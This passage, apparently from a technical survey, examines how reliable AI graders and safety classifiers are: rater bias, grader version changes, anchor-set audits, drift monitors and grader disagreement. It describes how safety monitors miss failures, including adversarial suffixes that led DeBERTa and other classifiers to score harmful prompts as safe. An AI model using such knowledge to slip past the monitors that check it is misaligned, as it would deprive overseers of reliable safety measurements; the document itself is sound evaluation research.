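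Severity is only part of a grader's error. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the standard model allows some raters to be stricter than others but treats them all as competent. Hierarchical rater models add a measure of how well each rater distinguishes good work from bad. Evaluators would need to measure both severity and this ability in graders like Li's, which were more lenient with stronger coding agents and worse at telling those agents' good patches from bad ones.

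*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) comes close to the test that evaluators need. Nine language models rated 5,990 social media comments for hatefulness, and the researchers used human ratings to fix each comment's true score. They estimated an adjustment for each combination of rater and target group, such as Muslims or gay people. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant. Each of the nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its overall severity predicted. With so many comments, even a small adjustment can be significant, so these biases were common but not necessarily all large.

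Replacing the target group with the model that wrote the text would make this a test of whether the grader treats models alike. Sachdeva and Boudol propose using Rasch models for graders of AI outputs, but they tested the approach only on comments written by people.

This design needs the human ratings because, if a Rasch model estimated quality from the graders' scores alone, any bias that all the graders shared would look like a difference in quality. Li's coding graders all erred in the same direction, so such a model would have overestimated the quality of the stronger agents' work.

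*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examined how 17 language-model graders and eight people scored 1,600 news summaries from 16 AI systems. It fitted separate Rasch models to the graders' and people's scores, and measured how far the scores still differed from the Rasch predictions. For summaries made by copying sentences, 52% of the graders' judgements counted as hard to score consistently, against 39% of people's. For summaries in new words, the figures were 49% and 54%. This suggests that the type of system matters, but the measure doesn't distinguish scores above the predictions from scores below them, so it can't show which systems the graders favoured.

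*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven graders gave stable scores when typos, line breaks or synonyms altered the grading prompt. The method estimates a separate set of thresholds for each version of the prompt while holding each output's quality fixed. An evaluator with reference scores could instead estimate a separate set for each evaluated model. But a threshold can't be estimated for a score the grader never gives, and the grader will probably never give a very safe model the worst scores.

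Item-response models can also hide grader error when researchers treat the grader's verdicts as fact. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted them to results from 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks, using each benchmark's own grader. They found three underlying abilities, one of which they call contextual harm. The two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two that match text strings instead of using a trained grader or language model. This shared grading method could explain part of their correlation, but testing that would require reference labels.

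### Evidence from essay scoring

Essay scoring has the longest tradition of checking raters for bias. Sunkavalli had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays, and 11 of those models score 1,400 English essays. On the Portuguese essays, the models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

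A fixed difference in strictness does no harm when one grader scores everything, but the graders' strictness also varied with the material. After adjusting for differences between the two sets of human scores, Sunkavalli found that 5 of the 11 graders differed in relative strictness between the Portuguese and English essays. Changing only the rubric, from separate criteria to a single overall score, caused shifts of similar size for several graders. The essays came without information about the writers, so Sunkavalli could not test for bias between groups of students.

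*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) points to a similar problem. Variation from particular combinations of student, task and rater was larger for AI raters than for human ones. With two tasks and two raters, score reliability was 0.71 for AI and 0.81 for humans.

Sunkavalli also checked whether the graders were harsher on better essays. The Portuguese data seemed to show this strongly, but some of the pattern was bound to appear by chance, because essays with unusually high human scores include some that the human marker overrated, and a fair grader will score those lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human marker's scores and compared the graders with a second marker. The effect remained for all 11 graders in two of the four essay sets, but was absent in a third and reversed in the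 fourth. Where it holds, a grader would understate a better model's improvement.

Errors in the reference labels can also make a grader seem to treat two models differently when it doesn't. In the running example, labelling mistakes lowered the grader's measured sensitivity to 0.74. The same mistakes would lower it to 0.62 on a model that fails half as often, because mislabelled outputs would make up a larger share of that model's apparent failures. An evaluator who finds a gap in sensitivity should therefore have someone recheck the outputs labelled as failures that the grader passed before concluding that the grader is the cause.

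### Where the tests have not been tried

Li's tests of invariance between evaluated models cover coding, web and customer-service agents. None of the studies described here uses human labels to test whether a safety grader that judges harmful replies is invariant between evaluated models. None tests invariance between safeguard configurations, such as one model with and without a filter, or applies equivalence tests to a grader's sensitivity on two models.

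Safety graders will be harder to test than coding graders because there are fewer failures to test them on. If a model fails 1% of the time, it takes about 20,000 outputs to collect 200 failures. Attacks can elicit failures faster, but graders often err differently on outputs produced under attack. A grader that treats two models alike under attack may therefore not do so in ordinary use.

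## Checking a grader that has been replaced or updated

The tests in the previous section compare two models under one fixed grader. The grader can also change, sometimes without the evaluation team knowing. A provider may update or retire the model behind an endpoint, someone may reword the rubric, or the team may switch to a newer release that looks better. After any of these changes, the error rates measured earlier are those of the old grader.

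In the replacement described in the first section, the new grader raised 31 false alarms instead of 48, so the flag rate fell to 6.7% although the model being graded had not changed. Correcting 6.7% with the old grader's error rates gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2.0%, which is half the true rate.

### How much a new version changes

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two grading prompts fixed and ran them on successive releases of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The graders rated how well a passage answered a search query on a four-point scale, with human ratings as the reference. Newer releases weren't consistently better. With the simpler prompt, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human ratings from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on another. With the second prompt,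 which breaks the rating into a list of questions, the same replacement raised agreement slightly.

A grader's average accuracy can also improve while many of its individual verdicts get worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, yet 5.7% of verdicts went from right to wrong. The figure was 28% when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, and 2.3% for the small update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the older model's correct verdicts, but they match the reported accuracies only if they are shares of all verdicts. GPT-5 mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the verdicts that GPT-4o mini had got right.

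Similar average accuracy is weak evidence that two versions of a grader are interchangeable. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four successive MiniMax models through the provider's interface. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between adjacent releases, and none of the nine tests found a significant difference. Those tests check whether the newer version corrects about as many errors as it introduces, so two versions could disagree on many outputs without showing a significant difference.

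The direction of a change is hard to predict. In Sunkavalli's essay-scoring study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4 on a 1,000-point scale, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. All five replacements in that study changed the graders' strictness by more than chance would explain.

The grading procedure can matter more than the model. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) audited a system that examines students by chat and updates its assessment after every turn. A different model re-graded 40 attempts from the full transcripts and matched the original grade only 35% of the time. The system's own model, re-grading the same way, also matched only about a third of the time, but the two re-gradings were within one grade of each other in 39 of 40 cases. A team should therefore treat a new prompt, a new way of combining scores or a new rule for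 reading the grader's replies as a new grader. Yang, Hou and Yang recommend recording how many replies the software could read and what it did with the rest. They could not interpret one of their own experiments because the software had counted some unreadable replies as votes for the first answer and had not recorded how many.

### Building an anchor set

The team runs the grader on its anchor set again whenever the grader might have changed. Since the outputs and their reference labels stay the same, any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the grader.

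The anchor set needs enough failures to measure sensitivity and enough acceptable outputs to measure specificity. Their proportions don't have to match real use, because the team calculates each rate separately. Both groups should include the kinds of output the grader will grade in use, such as partial answers, block messages and replies to disguised requests. The team should also keep anchors out of the sample used to tune the grader's prompt, or the results on them will overstate the grader's accuracy.

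Re-grading the same outputs makes the comparison efficient because only changed verdicts count. If all the changes are in the same direction, six are enough for significance at the 5% level. Six newly missed failures would be a 15-point fall in sensitivity with the running example's 40 known failures, but only a 3-point fall with 200.

Small changes in false alarms are harder to detect but matter more for the failure rate. Re-grading all 960 acceptable outputs in the running example would reveal the 17 false alarms that disappeared. A random sample of 200 would include only three or four of them, too few to distinguish from chance. Adding more outputs that the old grader wrongly flagged would produce more changes, but some of those verdicts would flip if the same grader ran again. The team should run the old grader on the anchors at least twice and count only the changes beyond the number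 that occur between those runs.

Old verdicts are worth saving because the old grader may disappear. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study, which Sunkavalli noticed because each grader regularly re-scored 12 fixed essays with its randomness setting at zero. A separate analysis found that grading 20 anchor essays three times with each version would usually reveal four of the five changes in strictness. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

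### Shifted scale, changed order and lost resolution

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied three pairs of successive open-weight models as graders of machine-learning research proposals. Open weights let them keep each version fixed. They used 348 proposals for which human reviewers had scored quality and identified defects. Of these, 48 served as anchors (12 sound, 12 flawed, and 24 ordinary).

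They describe three ways in which a new version can differ from the old one:

| Change | Sign on the anchors | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scale | Scores rise or fall, but outputs keep their order | Recalibrate the scores | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Changed order | Outputs swap places more often than when one version grades them twice | Re-score everything, or keep the old grader | Gemma 3 to 4 |
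| Lost resolution | Most outputs get the same score | Do not use the new grader | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, on both the anchors and the other proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The average difference between the two Gemma models was close to zero outside the anchors, but no single adjustment could turn the old scores into the new ones.

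Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its average was higher than its predecessor's, so a team that checked only the average would have concluded the new version was more lenient. If the team had used the grader to pick the best 30% of proposals, switching versions would have changed 59% of the selection. The update did not cause all of that change, because 38% of the old version's selection changed when it graded the same proposals twice.

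The model's written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. It failed when turning its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, and the same model gave varied scores when it reviewed computer code. A grader that passes an anchor check on one kind of task may therefore fail on another, so the anchors need to come from the task being graded.

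Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grader calls on the anchors, with three checks in this order:

1. If more than half the scores share one value, or the sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, do not use the new grader.
2. If the two versions rank the anchors less alike than each version does when it grades them twice, re-score everything or keep the old grader.
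3. If more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions change, recalibrate.

About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose graders that still worked, provided the set included both sound and flawed proposals. When eight anchors were drawn at random, 62% of draws had too few sound or too few flawed proposals to run the first check.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of the data, then tested the first and third checks on two later pairs available only through providers' interfaces. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger model was more lenient than its smaller one. Under the audit's rules, both pairs needed recalibration. For the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang also graded 220 other proposals, and 33% of pass-or-fail decisions changed, compared with 12.5% on the anchors. Recalibration cut the 33% to 19%. The anchors therefore revealed the problem but understated its size, whereas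 for Gemma they had overstated it.

The second check is stricter than Zhang and Yang's own conclusions. The rank correlation between the two Qwen versions was 0.61, slightly below each version's correlation with itself (0.68 and 0.70). Taken literally, the check would require re-scoring, but Zhang and Yang treat the change in Qwen as a shift in scale. Recalibrating Qwen's scores reduced the average error by only about 3%, which favours re-scoring when the team has the resources.

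For a yes-or-no grader, a J near zero is the equivalent of lost resolution. A shifted scale changes verdicts in only one direction, such as from flag to pass, while a changed order changes them in both directions. Order matters most when the verdict decides what happens to an individual output, such as whether to block it. To estimate a failure rate, the team can measure the new grader's sensitivity and specificity on the anchors and use them in the Rogan-Gladen correction. In the running example, using the new false-alarm rate of 3.2% and J of 0.87 brings the estimate back to 4%. The correction works only if the anchors resemble the outputs under test.

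### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

A team that monitors a product continuously may see scores fall without knowing whether the product or the grader changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, a separate paper from the study of coding agents described earlier, combines two monitors to answer this:

1. Before monitoring starts, people score a set of anchors. The team records the average gap between the grader's scores and theirs.
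2. During monitoring, a cheap grader scores every live output and the main grader scores a random sample. The first monitor looks for falling quality, separately for each topic and scoring criterion.
3. At regular intervals, the main grader re-scores a randomly chosen anchor. The second monitor checks whether the gap from the human scores has grown or shrunk.
4. If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". If the anchor monitor does so first, or within a set number of outputs after the live monitor (the guard window), the verdict is "judge", meaning that the grader changed. If the live monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor doesn't follow within the window, the verdict is "system".

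Both monitors use a sequential test that works like a series of bets. Suppose a grader caught 90% of the failure anchors at the start, and each bet is that its sensitivity has since fallen. The stake starts at 1. It is multiplied by 1.9 each time the grader misses a failure and by 0.9 each time it catches one. If sensitivity is still 0.90, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.75, the stake typically grows by about 8% per anchor and reaches 20 after about 37 anchors.

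An ordinary significance test lacks this protection. At the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so repeating it after every new observation makes a false alarm increasingly likely. In *Who Drifted*, a repeated z-test on a moving window raised false alarms in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

For each condition, Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 outputs, on assistant replies and on summaries, and changed the grader after the first 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other kept the model but made its prompt stricter. The table gives the number of runs with a correct "judge" verdict. The runs with the stricter prompt include 60 in which quality also fell.

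| Change | Set-up | Replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | 50 anchors, one re-scored per 20 outputs | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| More lenient model | 200 anchors, one re-scored per 5 outputs | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200 anchors, guard window of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 200 anchors, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The live monitor detects only falling scores, so the more lenient model could hardly have triggered it, and no run with that model produced a "system" verdict. The stricter prompt is a real test of attribution, and every wrong verdict in those runs was "system". These errors occur when the live monitor raises its alarm long before the anchor monitor. With only 50 anchors, re-scored once per 20 outputs, a large artificial shift in the grader led to a "system" verdict in 48 of 60 runs on replies and 58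 of 60 on summaries. A team that grades more live outputs therefore has to re-score anchors more often.

When the grader and the system change together, the verdict is "judge" by design, because the changed grader makes the live scores unreliable. A real fall in quality could go unnoticed until the team recalibrates the grader and rechecks the live outputs. The anchor monitor also pools all topics, so it is slow to detect a grader that has changed on only one of them.

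### What fixed anchors cannot show

Li proves that a change in the system being graded cannot affect the anchor results, because they depend only on the fixed outputs, their human labels and the current grader. For the same reason, anchors can't show when an unchanged grader makes new mistakes on a new model's outputs.

In the hidden regression described earlier, re-grading the old model's outputs would still give a sensitivity of 0.90, even though the grader caught only 40% of the new version's failures. The flag rate fell slightly, so a monitor for rising failures would not trigger either. The verdict would be "none", although the failure rate had doubled.

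A "system" verdict is also ambiguous. If a new model's refusals were wordier and the grader wrongly flagged more of them, the live monitor could raise an alarm while the anchors stayed stable. The team might then withdraw a model that was no less safe. "System" means only that the grader's version is probably not the cause. To find out whether the model got worse, the team needs reference labels on its outputs or, with less effort, can look for signs that the outputs themselves have shifted.

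Adding labelled outputs from each new model keeps an anchor set relevant. The team should re-grade the new batch separately from the original, because pooling harder cases with the original ones would make an unchanged grader look worse.

### A safety grader used as a training reward

Developers also train models by rewarding outputs that a grader rates as safe, so any change in the grader affects what the model learns. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studies Jev, a commercial grader that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. A developer can accept Jev's confident ratings and send uncertain ones to a stronger grader, but then harmful replies that Jev confidently rates as safe get no second check.

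The developer validates the grader in four stages: setting the confidence threshold, testing the grader on human-labelled replies, training a model with it to see whether harmful replies move into the unchecked region, and having people audit some of the replies it confidently passed. If the developer replaces the grader, they repeat all four stages. After a version update, they repeat the second and third stages and check that the old threshold still meets its accuracy target.

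When Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, the researchers repeated the test on fixed replies. Re-scoring 4,324 items cost $0.14, and the two versions agreed on 98% to 99% of them. The old threshold of 0.93 still met the target. Reapplying the original rule would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two items, so the researchers kept 0.93.

Agreement between versions did not mean the grader was accurate. The old version had confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies in one human-labelled set, and the new version passed 29. An anchor check that measured only change would have approved the update without revealing this weakness.

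Checking a grader on fixed replies isn't enough, because training a model against the grader can change how often harmful replies pass. When the reward was Jev's probability, the share of replies to harmful requests that were harmful but confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, for example from 1.48% to 0.54%. When the reward was the same grader's output reduced to yes or no, the share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Both of those models still rated as safer than the original on a standard attack benchmark, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

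These shares were measured against another automated grader, and people who checked a sample of the suspect replies judged only 13% of them harmful. The researchers therefore estimate that this reference grader overstates the level of missed harm seven- to ninefold. The human check did not include either run with the yes-or-no reward, so the rise in those runs still needs human confirmation.

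## Watching for shifts without new human labels

Li's anchor sets don't reveal new mistakes by an unchanged grader, and labelling every new model's outputs is slow and expensive. So developers also look for warning signs in the unlabelled outputs and the grader's verdicts.

In the hidden regression described earlier, the grader flags 7.8% of the new version's outputs. That flag rate fits a failure rate of 3.3% if the grader's sensitivity is still 0.90, or 8% if it has fallen to 0.40. It also fits a failure rate of zero if the false-alarm rate has risen to 7.8%. Even if the developer knew the false-alarm rate was still 5%, the failure rate could be anything from 2.9% upwards.

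### The identification problem

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a classifier's accuracy on new unlabelled data is generally unidentified, meaning that different accuracies could produce the same data. The result applies to AI graders because they are classifiers. An evaluator can work out a grader's accuracy on such data only by assuming enough about how the data changed to determine how the true labels depend on the new inputs. No single method therefore works for every kind of change.

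Researchers commonly make one of two assumptions, which give different answers in the hidden regression:

- **Label shift.** Failures look the way they did before, and so do acceptable outputs, but their proportions have changed. For a yes-or-no grader, this means that sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, so the estimated failure rate is 3.3%.
- **Covariate shift.** Outputs that look alike are as likely to be failures as before, but the mix of outputs has changed. If the developer looks only at the verdicts, this means that 43% of flagged outputs and 0.4% of passed outputs are still failures. The estimated failure rate is then 3.7%.

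The true rate is 8%, so both assumptions are wrong here, and nothing in the verdicts reveals this.

Covariate shift is more plausible if the developer looks at the whole text, because whether a text breaks the standard doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the method fails when the old examples are too unlike the new ones, as Afrin and Shihab found with questions from different tasks. Leong (2026) had the same problem when reweighting old examples to resemble new ones in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. For three of the four safety classifiers, the old and new texts were so easy to tell apart that every old example received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting did almost nothing. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers restored much of the adjustment for the two larger classifiers on one type of shift.

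Assuming a range for each error rate, as Shen and colleagues do, helps only if the ranges contain the true rates. With a sensitivity between 0.75 and 0.95 and a false-alarm rate between 4% and 6%, the flag rate of 7.8% implies a failure rate between 2.0% and 5.4%, which still does not include the true rate of 8%.

### Changes in flag rates and scores

The simplest signal is a change in the flag rate, but in the hidden regression the rate falls, so the new version looks safer. Many graders also give a score, such as the probability that a text is harmful, and the distribution of scores can change even when the flag rate doesn't. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. If 90% of the old scores and 60% of the new ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.30.

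Leong used this statistic to monitor four classifiers that score prompts for harm. Two were small fine-tuned models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of scores from the start of the stream.

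All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm. Leong counted 694 (86.8%) as valid detections and excluded the rest because the alarm came before the change or because a matching stream with no change also raised one. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. But the new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones were harmless, so the test shows that the monitor can detect a change in scores but, as Leong points out, does not show that it can detect a loss of accuracy.

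Another of Leong's tests, which comes closer to the hidden regression, used 22 harmful prompts with machine-optimised suffixes that had caused DeBERTa to score them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacked prompts scored about 0.01, much like harmless ones. A monitor on Llama Guard's scores detected it in 14 of 40 runs, because the suffixes mostly didn't work on that classifier. The 40 runs reuse the same 22 prompts, so these detection rates are not reliable, but they do show why a grader's own scores are a poor guide to failures that it confidently passes.

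Rare changes are hard to detect too. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, prompts of the new kind had to make up about 20% of traffic before the window test detected the change 80% of the time. In the hidden regression, missed failures are less than 5% of outputs. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected the change after about 930 prompts when the new kind made up 4% of traffic. However, its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic was close to 100% in one run and under 7% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

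Ordinary variety in harmless prompts also sets off alarms. When Leong mixed prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, the window test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the test on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A developer who calibrates a monitor on one benchmark and uses it on another should therefore expect many false alarms.

### Tests on the outputs themselves

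A developer can also compare the outputs directly. A language model converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. A two-sample test then checks whether the old and new embeddings could have come from the same source. One such test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average similarity of outputs within each group with the average similarity between groups.

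In Leong's study, this test detected all 120 shifted streams at the first opportunity, after 100 new prompts. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 10% depending on the classifier, but each rate was estimated from only 30 unchanged windows.

Such high sensitivity is less useful for comparing model versions. A new version will almost always write somewhat differently, so with enough outputs the test will detect a change whether or not the grader's error has changed. The size of the change isn't a reliable guide to the grader's error either. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the distance between old and new images could predict how much accuracy image classifiers would lose. The distances were useful for artificial distortions such as noise and blur, but did not reliably predict the loss on natural changes such as sketches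 or video frames.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Guillory and colleagues had more success with the classifiers' confidence. Their method, difference of confidences, uses a fall in average confidence to predict a loss of accuracy. If a grader's average confidence were 93% on the old outputs and 90% on the new ones, the simplest version would predict a three-point loss. A regression that used the difference as an input cut the prediction error on natural image changes by nearly half compared with the other methods.

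Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, uses the labelled old outputs to set a confidence cut-off. In the running example, the grader is wrong on 52 of 1,000 outputs, so the developer would choose the cut-off that 5.2% of those outputs fall below. If 9% of the new outputs fell below it, the predicted error rate would be 9%. On a range of image and language datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. Garg and colleagues state that the method must still fail on some kinds of change.

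Both methods assume that confidence keeps roughly the same relationship to correctness, so they miss confident errors like those DeBERTa made on the attacked prompts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for relying only on the evaluated model, whose predictions become biased when the data shifts. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports an extreme case with a probe that detects when a video model has seen enough to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe was 14% accurate at its old threshold and 87% accurate at a threshold chosen with the new data.

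Even a perfect estimate of the grader's accuracy would not give the failure rate. In the hidden regression, the grader is wrong on 9.4% of the new outputs and flags 7.8% of them. A developer who knew both figures could conclude only that the failure rate is between 1.6% and 17.2%, because the errors could be almost any mix of missed failures and false alarms. The rise in the error rate from 5.2% to 9.4% would still be a good reason to label some outputs.

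With yes-or-no verdicts, estimating the failure rate under label shift is the same as using the transported correction described earlier. *Have I Seen Enough?* points out that such an estimate uses the rate of positive verdicts at the threshold that may have stopped working.

Scores with several levels can partly test the label-shift assumption. Under label shift, the distribution of new scores should be a mix of the distributions for old failures and old acceptable outputs. Suppose the grader rated 2% of the old acceptable outputs and 5% of the old failures "uncertain". Any mix would have between 2% and 5% rated "uncertain", so if the grader now rates 9% of outputs that way, the assumption is wrong. The test misses new failures that the grader scores like acceptable outputs, because a mix still fits the scores.

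### Predicting where the grader goes wrong

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. The method uses old labelled data to choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones, then tracks the share of new cases whose predicted error is above it. It raises an alarm when that share rises by more than a set tolerance, after allowing for repeated checking.

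They tested this on four tables of data about subjects such as house prices and bicycle hire. They removed most examples of one subgroup from the training data, so that the main model would perform poorly on it, then gradually reintroduced the subgroup during monitoring. The error predictors were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error, but they still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. Usually no more than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false alarms, although this reached 40% in some tests.

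The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of cases wrongly marked as large errors does not rise in use. The researchers found only small violations, but checking the assumption requires labels. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many harmful shifts the system misses. The grader in the running example would be harder to monitor this way, because the old labels contain only four missed failures to learn from.

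Having some new labels makes the problem much easier. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) controls the false-alarm rate without restricting how the data may change, as long as some true labels arrive, even after a delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also controls the false-alarm rate, and combines labels with model predictions as PPI does.

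### Disagreement between graders

If two graders give the same output different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreements between graders to build an alarm. For every possible number of true failures, the alarm checks whether all the graders could meet a required standard given their verdicts. If there is no number for which they could, at least one grader falls short, although the alarm can't tell which.

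Suppose the developer requires a sensitivity of at least 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A grader that flags 78 of 1,000 outputs can meet that standard only if at most 86 of them are failures. If another grader flags 160 of the same outputs, it can meet the standard only if at least 116 are failures. These conditions can't both hold, so the developer knows without any labels that at least one of the graders is below standard.

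Comparing verdicts output by output reveals more than comparing the number of flags. In the hidden regression, suppose a second grader still has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first grader's. It would flag about 118 outputs, which is compatible with the first grader's 78. But the two would disagree on about 134 outputs, and two graders that met the standard could disagree on at most 108, so the alarm would go off.

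Tracking disagreement between two graders would not reveal the change if the second grader missed the same failures as the first. The two would then disagree on only about 87 outputs, all of them false alarms by one grader or the other. Two good graders would have disagreed on about 98 of the old version's outputs, so the developer would see disagreement fall as the failure rate doubled.

The alarm can also understate a problem. Corrada-Emmanuel applied it to 25 comparisons of chatbot replies, graded by GPT-4 and by a panel of people. The verdict counts proved that at least one grader was less than about 46% accurate on some type of verdict, but the lowest true accuracy was 14%. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) reports a similar result for three language models grading a fourth model's arithmetic, where one pair disagreed too much for both to meet the standard.

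In Leong's data, disagreement between classifiers worked well for detecting an attack on one of them. Of 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, a comparison with Llama Guard caught 37 and a comparison with Text-Moderation caught 46. But the attacker had optimised the suffixes only against DeBERTa. In a separate test on two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, an attacker with access to both versions got them both to score 11 of 20 prompts as safe, although one of the versions had already scored some of those prompts as safe before the attack.

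### Why agreement is weak evidence

Several studies in 2026 measured how often language-model graders make the same mistakes. They use the effective number of independent graders, calculated from the number of graders k and the average correlation r between their errors:

effective graders = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found this for nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another on questions that 100 people each had labeled. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models did no better on the same kind of task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two replies, including on a safety dataset.

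| Graders | Material | Error correlation | Effective graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models (Kohli) | Sentence inference | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | Sentence inference | not given | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| 5 small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | General replies | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | General replies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three | Safety replies | 0.60 | 1.4 |
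| 6 frontier and 5 small open models | General replies | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine graders agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 90.9% of those verdicts matched the human majority. Independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of them. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy, even when they could use the correct answers. People disagree on many of these questions, so unanimous errors may be rarer when the standard is clear.

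Graders from different companies can still make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, compared with 0.40 between Google's models. The three frontier models in the table were each 91% to 93% accurate on general replies, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, so a weaker but different grader may give better warnings than a second strong one.

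A low correlation measured on old outputs is not reassuring either. Hossain and colleagues show that when some graders share a weakness the rest of the panel lacks, the measured correlation can fall while the majority verdict becomes less reliable.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that AI graders and people gave to answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On linguistic quality, the correlation was 0.36 both among graders and among people, but only 0.21 between graders and people. On a rubric with checkable requirements, the correlation between graders and people was 0.42, close to the 0.47 among people. Agreement between graders is therefore probably more informative when a failure has a checkable definition than when it depends on a judgement such as how harmful a reply is.

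### Planted failures and mechanical checks

A developer can create labelled failures instead of looking for them. For example, they can have the new model rewrite known failures in its own style, then measure how many the grader flags. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) similarly generates test items with a known correct score and measures how often graders give that score.

If the grader flagged 180 of 200 failures in their original form but only 80 after rewriting, it would be less sensitive to failures in the new style. A person should check a sample to confirm that the rewritten outputs are still failures, but this takes far less work than searching for naturally occurring failures in that style.

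The opposite result is much weaker evidence. Planted failures include only the kinds the developer already knows about, and rewriting changes their style without making them subtler. If the new version's real failures are harder to spot, the grader could catch 90% of the planted ones but only 40% of the real ones.

Without a grader, the developer can count empty replies, identical replies, replies that stop mid-sentence and replies that match a filter's block message. To catch updates that cut conversations short, *GAUGE* checks whether an agent finished the conversation. These counts take little compute and are easy to interpret, but they can't detect a harmful answer that is fluent and complete.

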